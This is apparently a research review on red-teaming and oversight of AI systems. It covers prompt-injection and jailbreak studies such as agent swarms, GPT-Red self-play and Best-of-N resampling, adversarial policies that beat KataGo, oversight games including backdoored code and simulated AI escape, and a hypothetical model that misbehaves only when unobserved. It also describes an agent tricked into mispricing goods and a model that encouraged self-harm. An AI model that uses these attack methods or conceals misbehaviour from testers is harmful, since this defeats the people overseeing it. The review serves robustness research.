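Four of Meta's early Llama models were harder to jailbreak than the general trend would predict from their modest ability. This is probably because of heavy safety training, which made early Llama models refuse often, sometimes even when a request was harmless. A model that refuses this readily can resist an attack without understanding it.

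Capable models can also be easy to break. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash resisted poorly, although they do well on standard tests of ability. The early Llama models, by contrast, were less capable but hard to break. A target's general ability is evidently a poor guide to its robustness unless one also knows how its developer trained it.

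A smaller experiment suggests that the target's training can matter more than anything else. In *ACEA* (2026), an attacking system and a defending system compete over a third model, the target. Against the weakest defence, one attacker succeeded in 21 of 30 rounds with one target but never succeeded with another.

These results make the capability-gap curve harder to interpret. The more capable models in such a study are often newer, and developers of newer models have usually had more practice at making them refuse. Some of the protection that appears to come from a target's capability may therefore come from better safety training. This would not undermine the finding that more capable attackers do better, because researchers can compare different attackers on the same target.

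### Evidence from newer models and attackers

Some recent results fit the forecast that people will struggle against more capable targets. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that all 140 valid attempts to attack the models Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 during multi-step browser tasks failed. Another 40 attempts, using recreations of well-known attacks from earlier papers, also failed. Removing the safety instructions from the models' prompts made no difference, which suggests that the resistance came from training.

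Kurakin and colleagues report similar results from a public contest in which people wrote prompt injections. When testers replayed the contest's attacks against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, fewer than 1% worked. But people had written those attacks for other models, so the low success rate is weaker evidence about what the same people could do if they studied the new models and adapted their attacks.

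Kurakin and colleagues built a swarm of AI agents to see what an adaptive attacker could do. Teams of agents write injections, try them on the target and revise them. They post notes on a shared board and can see the other teams' best attempts. Each team starts with a suggested strategy, which may include examples that worked before.

The researchers tested the swarm on 100 scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the booking system returns a message containing hidden text. The attack succeeds if the agent then records someone's vital signs in a separate health program, with almost exactly the details the attacker chose. The researchers made the attackers' goals harmless so that a target couldn't resist just by recognising that an action was dangerous.

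Every target, including models that had held up well in the human contest, became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. This is the closest recent support for the capability-gap curve from a different kind of attack. It also shows how a developer can use amplification to regain an advantage after human attacks have stopped working. The Gemini models ran without their external defences against prompt injection, so the results apply to the models themselves, not to the products that contain them.

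The swarm had a kind of feedback that the bookkeeping model's adversary lacks. An attempt earned part of the score if the agent used the right program but entered the wrong details, so the swarm had a signal that it was getting closer. A target that misbehaved only when every condition was met would give no partial credit, and the swarm's advantage might be much smaller.

### Attacking skill without general ability

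General ability seems to help attackers, but results vary widely between models. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, could jailbreak weaker models and sometimes models of their own generation with only a set of instructions as preparation. The attackers planned in notes that the target couldn't see, and models that reasoned better were more effective at jailbreaking.

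In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), however, the most successful attacker was Phi-3.5-mini, which has about four billion parameters. It succeeded in 10.3% and 13.0% of test cases in two sets of results, compared with 6.7% and 7.3% for the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2. The larger model was the better attacker within the Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 families, consistent with the capability-gap curve, but the smaller model was better within the Phi family. The study tested faithfulness, meaning whether a model's answers stick to the information it has, so skill at eliciting errors may have mattered more than skill at persuasion.

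Training can also improve an attacker without making it generally stronger. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) compared specially trained attackers with Qwen3-8B writing attacks without that training. The trained attackers did better, even on goals absent from their training and under a different measure of success from the one used to reward them. A capability gap measured on MMLU-Pro could miss this gain.

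The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that trained attackers with only a billion parameters can jailbreak much larger models, and weak programs have beaten far stronger ones at the board game Go. An adversary with less general ability than its target will therefore not necessarily miss the target's failures, but it probably needs enough of the particular abilities on which those failures depend. Training and feedback may supply those abilities more cheaply than a larger model would.

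### Why jailbreaks are only a partial test

Most of this evidence comes from attacks with a goal specified in advance. Panfilov and colleagues, for example, gave their attackers 50 harmful behaviours to elicit. An adversary looking for malign failures may have no information about whether the target has any, or what they involve. It has to search for both the behaviour and the circumstances that produce it, and greater ability could matter more for that search than for jailbreaking.

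The targets' motives also differ. A jailbroken chatbot gives in to someone else's harmful request, while the bookkeeping model would be pursuing its own aim and would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test. An attacker's story can work even if the chatbot recognises it as fiction, because a fictional request for a dangerous recipe can still produce a real recipe. These experiments therefore do little to test the premise that an adversary must create a situation the target believes is real.

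Jailbreaks are also comparatively common, since an equally capable attacker succeeds on 31% of the behaviours within 25 tries. It is therefore unclear how much a capability gap would matter if failures occurred on only one input in a billion. It could matter more, because random attempts would almost never succeed and the adversary would have to find the right input by reasoning. It could also matter less, if the right input were so obscure that even a much stronger adversary had little chance of finding it.

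Even for ordinary jailbreaks, the success rates on the curve depend on the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight methods of judging harmfulness to identical model outputs. The choice of method and cutoff changed the attack success rates, and in one comparison it changed which of two models looked more robust. The general pattern that better attackers succeed more often is probably more reliable than the curve's exact slope or intercept.

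### Overseeing a system that is trying to get away with something

Some experiments do give the stronger system a reason to hide what it is doing. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) has language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from achieving its goal. It focuses mainly on cases where the opponent is more capable than the overseer. Most of the games test the ability to recognise or prevent misbehaviour, so they are more relevant to Christiano's original claim about overseers than to producing inputs that cause failures.

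Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings, which chess players use to measure relative strength. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ in a particular game and its opponent has rating $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give a 50% chance. An overseer that is 400 points behind has about a 9% chance.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They expected general ability to make no difference until a model could play the game at all, then to improve its play steadily, and to stop helping once the model had mastered the game. They found this pattern in a simple counting game, in which models eventually discovered the perfect strategy.

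The effect of a gap in general ability therefore depends on how much general ability improves skill at the game. Suppose the overseer and its opponent would be evenly matched if they had the same general rating, but the opponent's rating is 400 points higher. If each point of general ability adds one point of skill, the overseer wins about 9% of the time. If it adds half a point, the overseer is 200 points behind in skill and wins about 24% of the time. If both models have mastered the game, the gap in general ability makes no difference.

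Results from the four games show how much this varies. The last column gives the forecast chance of successful oversight when the system under oversight leads by 400 points in general ability:

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Forecast success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
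| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is much less encouraging than it looks, because an overseer that picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. The low 9.4% for Wargames is probably due more to the game favouring escape than to the opponent's greater capability, since more capable models were hardly any better at escaping than less capable ones.

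Backdoor Code comes closest to testing whether greater ability produces failures that a weaker examiner can't recognise. One model altered a program so that it passed its normal tests but gave a wrong answer on a particular input. The overseer then inspected the program for anything suspicious. Stronger models won more often because more of their altered programs worked as intended. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those from weaker models, so their higher win rate does not show that a strong examiner is needed.

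In Backdoor Code, even the strongest models barely won half their games against the weakest overseers. The forecast that oversight would succeed only 10% of the time therefore seems to depend on extending the fitted lines to opponents stronger than any in the experiment. If the trend changes beyond that point, for example because both sides master the game, the forecast could be badly wrong.

The forecasts also assume that developers choose the best number of stages for oversight. A trusted model can oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If three stages each have a 90% chance of success and their failures are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 73%. Engels and colleagues calculated that several stages can help greatly when the game favours overseers, but that a single stage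 appears best when the opponent would have the advantage even at equal general ability.

Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive instead of training them to, partly because they couldn't retrain the proprietary ones. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and the escape attempts were role-play. Stronger models trained at length to deceive might learn to make their backdoors both harder to notice and more likely to work, which would put a weaker overseer at a greater disadvantage than in these games.

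## Weaker adversaries that defeat stronger targets

In Engels and colleagues' forecasts, a much less capable overseer usually loses, but in some other contests the weaker side wins almost every time. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) reports early examples among simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete by playing against older versions of their opponents.

In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The target was the runner, which lost to a normal blocker 47% of the time. Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker against this runner alone, and it won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner received readings of the blocker's joints and moved badly in response.

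To check this explanation, the researchers replaced those readings with fixed ones from a typical starting position. Unable to see its opponent, the runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, but it did worse than before against the normal blocker. Blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so strange behavior alone was not enough to defeat the runner.

The adversary trained for 20 million steps, under 3% of the targets' training, and could observe only the runner's actions. The method was less reliable in other games. In sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel. Kneeling beat one target 88% of the time but did worse than ordinary opponents against two others. The method also did poorly with four-legged robots, which have fewer joints for an adversary to manipulate.

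### Beating KataGo without playing Go well

The robots played below human level, so their vulnerability might have come from their limited ability. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go-playing program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined. Without search, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than any human.

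The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, it had what Wang and colleagues call grey-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. Its search used this access to take the opponent's replies from KataGo's network, instead of assuming that the opponent would play as the adversary would.

Wang and colleagues first trained the adversary against early versions of KataGo, because an untrained adversary would lose every game against the latest version and learn little from the losses. They moved it on to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough. Once it reached the latest version, they gradually increased the amount of search that version used.

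The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with that rule in place. It won all 1,048 games against this version without search, and 97.3% of games against the ordinary version with 4,096 visits. KataGo lost 72% of 50 games even with ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), which Wang and colleagues estimated at about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A later, higher estimate of KataGo's training compute lowers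 the share to 10%.

This adversary plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it had a novice's ranking after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

The adversary wins by building a small group of stones, letting KataGo form a ring around it, and then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo could escape by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would, but its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. More search reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

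The trap doesn't depend on one exact sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's games and, without computer assistance, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The adversary gained nothing from searching beyond 600 visits per move, although looking further ahead normally makes a Go program stronger.

The argument for a highly capable adversary assumes that failures depend on distinctions that only a comparably capable reader draws. KataGo failed because it missed a distinction that novices draw easily, so the argument doesn't apply here. The adversary was also better than KataGo at one narrow task, forecasting who would win these games. Its forecasts were more cautious and changed more gradually, and an observer who knew how these games usually ended would have good reason to trust them over KataGo's. This resembles Christiano's dominance condition,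 restricted to a single kind of position.

### Three defences and the adversaries that beat them

KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training. From December 2022, a small share of the program's practice games began from positions containing the trap, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own by training new adversaries against each.

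The first defence ran for nine rounds, each of which trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The second defence replaced KataGo's network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, to test whether the older design was causing the blind spot.

| Defence | Target's visits per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost as a share of the target's |
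|---|---|---|---|
| Trap positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Trap positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary from the loop | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last compute figure is high because it includes the original adversary's training and because the transformer had relatively little training. Adapting that adversary to the transformer took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer.

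Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, but training KataGo on one did not reliably protect it against the next. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recovering. An adversary exploiting this weakness beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits.

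The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier adversary from the loop, and the separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo had 4,096 visits instead of 512. The defended program was weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games against the undefended one. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. A developer in this position would benefit more from a wider variety of adversaries, found with less computing, than from one that plays better Go.

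### Specialised investigators for language models

Language models accept a far wider range of inputs than a Go program, so an adversary has much more to search. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do this search in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. Their investigator receives a description of a behaviour and writes a single prompt intended to produce it.

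The training starts by running the problem backwards. The researchers collect the target's responses to ordinary prompts, then train the investigator to guess the prompt from the response. Next, they reward it for prompts that make a chosen response more likely. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response, the reward is

$$\log p_m(y\mid x)$$

where $p_m$ is the probability that the target assigns to the response. This probability can rise long before the target actually gives the response, so the investigator can learn from near misses. Left to itself, the investigator often settled on one trick, such as asking the target to repeat a phrase. Li and colleagues therefore added rounds that penalise the strategies it has already found.

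The investigators succeeded on every harmful request in a set when attacking a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and on 98% when attacking one with 70 billion, so the larger model's extra ability gave it almost no protection. Investigators also made models state falsehoods or behave strangely in over 80% of cases.

Such training does not automatically produce a broad search. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model succeeded less often, but its successful attacks were slightly more varied than those from the best trained attackers.

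Rare behaviours are also hard to find, because an adversary that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from. Schwettmann's *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes a remedy developed at Transluce. A second model proposes examples of the behaviour, and the researchers use them to calculate a lower bound on how likely the target is to produce it. This bound gives the adversary a smoother reward. With this method, an investigator found a situation in which a Qwen model encouraged a distressed user to self-harm. Schwettmann argues that specialised agents trained on large amounts of safety data can keep pace with more capable systems. The Qwen example supports this claim for a rare failure that the target did not try to hide.

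### Replacing skill with many attempts

An adversary with almost no skill can succeed if it can try enough times. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used a program that makes random changes to a harmful request, such as altering the capitalisation, and resubmits it until the target gives a harmful answer. They tested 159 requests and checked the apparent successes by hand. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, with the request unaltered, worked for 0.6% of the requests. With up to 100 altered attempts per request, 41% worked, and with up to 10,000, 78% did.

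Chance did much of the work. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted an altered request that had succeeded, it worked again only about 20% of the time. They described the effect of repetition with a power law:

$$-\ln(s)=aN^{-b}$$

Here $s$ is the share of requests that succeed at least once in $N$ attempts, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. A curve through the Claude results at 100 and 10,000 attempts has $b\approx0.28$, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves $-\ln(s)$. This curve gives an $s$ of 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted such curves to the first 1,000 attempts on several models and predicted the results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

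Forecasts much further ahead are riskier. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success does not follow a clean power law. In the experiments in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some harmful behaviours appeared on nearly every attempt, others appeared rarely, and a large share never appeared in 100 attempts. A hundred failures cannot show that a behaviour is impossible, because they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 3.6% per attempt.

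Attacks that build on earlier attempts can also have diminishing returns. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) includes an attack that revises its request over several steps. Of the attack's 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, and the yield had fallen sharply by the third.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to work for 100% of them when the judge checked only for refusal phrases. The figure was 50% with a stricter judge and 42% in an informal manual review.

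The research organisation FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks. A cheap adversary can therefore defeat some leading models, but the failed attacks don't show whether a larger budget would have broken the others.

### When attack and defence both receive more computing

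If developers can keep raising the number of attempts an attack needs, a weak adversary may eventually become useless. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly this happens. Most of their targets were language models with 7.6 million to nearly 12 billion parameters, which they had trained to classify text, for example as spam. The adversary was a search program with no general ability. Its main method used the target's internal gradients to choose a short string of characters to add to the text.

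Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, the attack succeeded in almost 100% of cases against the smallest model and in under 20% against the largest. But on spam, one model was more vulnerable than another a fiftieth of its size. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures attacks by the computing power they use, also finds that being larger helps models more against some types of attack than others.

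Adversarial training was far more dependable, cutting success rates on several tasks from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. But attackers could keep up at a lower cost. Let $D$ be the computing spent on adversarial training and $A$ the computing an attacker needs to succeed in 2% of cases. Howe and colleagues' results fit a relationship of the form

$$A\propto D^{k},\qquad k<1$$

for every model size they studied. If $k$ were 0.5, for instance, a developer who spent four times as much would only double the attacker's cost. When both sides double their spending, the attacker gains.

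The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. If the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large and well-trained model will eventually take more compute than defending it. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the small classifiers tested and assumes that the attacker uses only methods the model has trained against. Regardless of size, models trained against adversarial strings at the end of a text were still vulnerable to adversarial strings at the beginning.

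### What can replace general ability

These cases suggest that the adversary needs a realistic chance of producing a failing input within its budget, rather than general superiority over the target. The judge must also recognise the failure. General ability helps with both, but specialised training, access to the target or many attempts can replace much of it. Training helps only if the adversary can sometimes earn the reward, access only if it reveals something relevant to the failure, and repeated attempts only if each has some chance of success.

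The evidence for replacement is strong for blind spots, such as KataGo's ring, and for jailbreaks of models that refuse inconsistently. In these cases, the target fails whenever it receives the right input, whether or not it is being tested. There is no comparable evidence for a target that deliberately conceals its failures, such as the bookkeeping model that steals only when it is confident the opportunity is real.

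An adversary training against that model might never earn a reward. Training it first against earlier versions of the model, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, could help if those versions stole more carelessly. But adversaries that had learned to beat an early KataGo did not transfer well to later versions, and a model might likewise change how it steals as it improves. Making many attempts would help if one invented ledger in a million were convincing, but not if the adversary made the same telltale error in all of them.

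Access looks like the most promising replacement, though the evidence comes from failures that researchers planted. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent used a tool for reading a model's internals to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that the models do not admit to when asked. They also built an agent that investigates these models with a range of tools. However, refusing to admit a behaviour is a simple form of concealment, which a model can learn without being able to judge when misbehaving would be safe.

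## Training a strong adversary alongside its targets: GPT-Red and self-play

An adversary trained against one fixed target can lose most of its usefulness once the developer retrains that target. This happened with KataGo and the ring trap, so researchers had to train new adversaries. In self-play, developers train the adversary and the target against each other at the same time, which avoids this cycle. The adversary gets a reward when the target fails, the target gets one when it resists, and both keep changing.

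The term "self-play" comes from programs that learn board games by playing against copies of themselves. An opponent that improves at a similar pace stays beatable, so both sides keep earning rewards to learn from. But self-play can leave large gaps in what a program learns. KataGo became superhuman at Go this way without learning to defend against the ring attack.

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, the largest published use of self-play for safety. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, both indirect (through material that an AI agent reads) and direct (where a user tries to override the developer's instructions). Wallace and colleagues trained it with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its recent GPT-5 models.

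### The training loop

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. It trained alongside a varied group of targets that included OpenAI's most robust earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5 itself. It therefore started with no advantage in general ability over its strongest opponent. Each round of training has seven steps:

1. The training software picks a task and a target. For example, a user might ask an agent to write the agenda for a children's football camp.
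2. The software picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as a web page that the agent will read. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the agenda tell parents to pay their fees into the attacker's account.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the target, studies the result and revises the attack. It then submits a final version, and the software discards the trial runs.
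4. Programs and language models check that the attack stays within the threat model. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The software inserts the attack, and the target continues the task from that point.
6. The judge scores both sides. GPT-Red has to achieve its goal, while the target has to ignore the planted instructions and finish the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

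The target has to finish the task because otherwise it could earn full marks by stopping whenever it saw anything unusual. OpenAI made many of these tasks from exercises it already used to teach its models skills such as browsing, coding and handling email. As its models learn new kinds of work, OpenAI can turn that work into new material for the adversary.

The threat model lets GPT-Red change one tool response or a limited set of unprotected files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at the point of attack. It cannot see the target's weights, but it can query the target a limited number of times. It often receives the probabilities the target assigned to its own words, which can show that a failed attack came close to succeeding.

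Wallace and colleagues separately tested the value of queries, using a helpful-only model with no special training as the adversary. With the same number of queries, it broke more test cases when it revised each attack based on the last result than when it made independent attempts. The advantage grew with more queries.

Training an adversary to win also teaches it to exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one exercise, the target was told never to output symbols or pictograms. The adversary asked it to reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their adversaries commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. They also reject jailbreak attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask the target to translate or reword it, because the reply would give an attacker nothing new.

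### One target or many

In preliminary runs with a single target, the adversary often settled on a narrow class of attacks. An attack that reliably beats the only target keeps earning reward, so the adversary gains little by finding another. Wallace and colleagues then added targets that were robust to different kinds of attack. Because no single attack worked well against all of them, the adversary had to probe each one for its own weaknesses.

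The researchers trained an adversary against nine targets with fixed weights, then tried the attacks it found for each target on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the adversary was tailoring them to each target. The test doesn't show how many different kinds of attack the adversary could produce, or whether it missed any.

Training against a changing target can also make an adversary's attacks more varied. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared an adversary trained against a fixed target with one trained in self-play. The adversary with the fixed target used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no single tactic appeared in more than 30% of the self-play adversary's attacks. GPT-Red's preliminary runs show that training against a single target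 can still lead to repetitive attacks, even if that target keeps learning.

Self-play can also cycle through the same attacks and defences. A target may lose its resistance to an old attack as it learns to resist a new one, while the adversary forgets a method that would work again. Wallace and colleagues tested for this by running saved versions of the adversary against saved versions of the target. Later adversaries almost always did better than earlier ones against every version of the target, so there was little sign of forgetting. Adversaries trained against a single fixed target did well against that target but worse against others.

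Bringing back old opponents is a more direct remedy. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained both sides against a mixture of current and past opponents in simulated tasks with software tools. Under attack, the target completed its task safely in 54.1% of cases, compared with 51.7% when each side faced only the current version of the other. The adversary succeeded against an untrained target 65.7% of the time, compared with 58.2% when only the target had faced past opponents and 63.1% when only the adversary had. These figures come from a single training run, so the target's small gain could be due to chance.

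### How well GPT-Red attacks

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios from a public contest in indirect prompt injection. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or their goals. The target was GPT-5.1, an older model that OpenAI had not trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. The researchers report that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

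Access to the target explains part of this lead. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack and much better when it could query the target, but GPT-Red still outperformed it.

Another test shows more clearly what the specialised training added. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 used the same tools to attack a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios, with three runs each. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Since GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, its advantage must come from its attack training, not a larger or newer underlying model.

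GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation of the agent and then used its attack on the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI used GPT-Red to write attacks for the training of GPT-5.6, but only after GPT-Red had finished its own training. GPT-5.6 was therefore not one of GPT-Red's self-play opponents. It learned from an adversary that had stopped learning, although GPT-Red could still adapt its attacks by querying a target. The main results are:

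| Test | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in the contest scenarios | GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a domain withheld from training | GPT-5.6 | Resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | GPT-5.1, then GPT-5.6 | Resistance rose from 5.2% to 95.9% |

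The figure below 4% is a share of attempts and the 84% is a share of scenarios, so they aren't directly comparable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% on the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 54% of the time. Repeated attempts on one scenario probably aren't independent, so the real figure may be considerably lower. OpenAI also ran the contest scenarios without the external safeguards that protect its products, which makes success more likely than it would be for a real attacker.

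The withheld tests measure how far the resistance extends beyond the attacks used in training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also withheld one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, where the model uses tools to work on software. At the lower end of the range of results, nearly half of the attacks still worked. Some of these may be scoring errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can prevent any model from reaching 100%.

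Robustness improved most against fake chain-of-thought attacks, which imitate a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's models changed in many other ways between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, so GPT-Red may not explain all of the improvement. A smaller controlled experiment gives better evidence of what self-play contributes. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5 model against an untrained adversary, an untrained adversary with queries, and an adversary that learned through self-play. The target trained in self-play improved fastest and became the most robust on separate tests of direct injection.

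GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the contest; one apparent failure was a scoring error. But people had written those attacks for other models, and GPT-Red had not trained against GPT-5.6 either. KataGo's history suggests that an adversary trained against the improved target could find more weaknesses.

OpenAI plans to repeat the process, using each more robust model to train a stronger adversary. It has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, though that comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better adversary.

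### Where GPT-Red had less practice

GPT-Red has had less training on tasks involving images, on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and on content-policy jailbreaks, which seek material that a model should refuse to provide. Wallace and colleagues name all three as areas for further work and caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. GPT-Red's search is limited by the goals OpenAI supplies during training as well as by its skill.

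Later tests fit this pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on versions released in August, found that Sol and Luna resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as their recent predecessors. The large gains against prompt injection therefore came without a clear gain against these jailbreaks, which GPT-Red had practised less. The evidence is tentative because OpenAI tested the models at their lowest reasoning settings and describes the results as directional.

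In the same report, the newer model gets a perfect score for resisting known injections in connected services such as email. GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier model, already had a perfect score on that test, so the result cannot show whether the newer model is better. A developer needs new attacks to measure further progress, which is one reason to keep training the adversary.

### The equilibrium argument

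Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect self-play to produce a safe target. In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both roles. It writes a prompt $y_A$ as the adversary, using a strategy $\pi_A$, and a reply $y_D$ as the target, using a strategy $\pi_D$. A judge gives the pair a score $r(y_A,y_D)$, which is −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, with refusals scoring 0.

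The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. The target tries to raise the average score and the adversary tries to lower it:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(y_A,y_D)\right]$$

At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Liu and colleagues prove that the target's reply to every prompt is then safe. If the target gave an unsafe reply to some prompt, the adversary could send that prompt every time and hold the target's score at −1. An equilibrium adversary must do at least as well, so the equilibrium score would also be −1. But the target could raise its score to 0 by refusing everything, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

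The conclusion covers even rare triggers that nobody has tried, and the proof does not refer to a capability gap. But the theorem assumes that the adversary can send any prompt at all. For the bookkeeping model, this includes a ledger convincing enough to make it believe it can steal safely. A weaker adversary may be unable to write that ledger, so the theorem assumes away the problem that a stronger adversary is meant to solve.

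The judge must also be accurate, because the theorem defines a safe reply as one the judge scores as safe. If the judge scores a particular kind of theft as safe, the bookkeeping model can commit it at equilibrium.

Training must then reach an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues say their theorem does not guarantee. An equilibrium requires that no better strategy exists for either side, but training may settle because neither side has found one. If only one prompt causes a failure and the adversary never tries it, the adversary receives no reward to guide it toward that prompt.

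The proof also assumes that the target always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but language models usually sample from many possible replies. For such a model, the same reasoning shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. If a safe and helpful reply scored 0.5, the model could reply unsafely a third of the time and still average 0.

The proof is also harder to apply when the target has to be useful. Liu and colleagues describe a version of the game in which the target may not refuse harmless requests. Refusing every request would break this rule, so the proof would need a different fallback that is both allowed and safe on every prompt.

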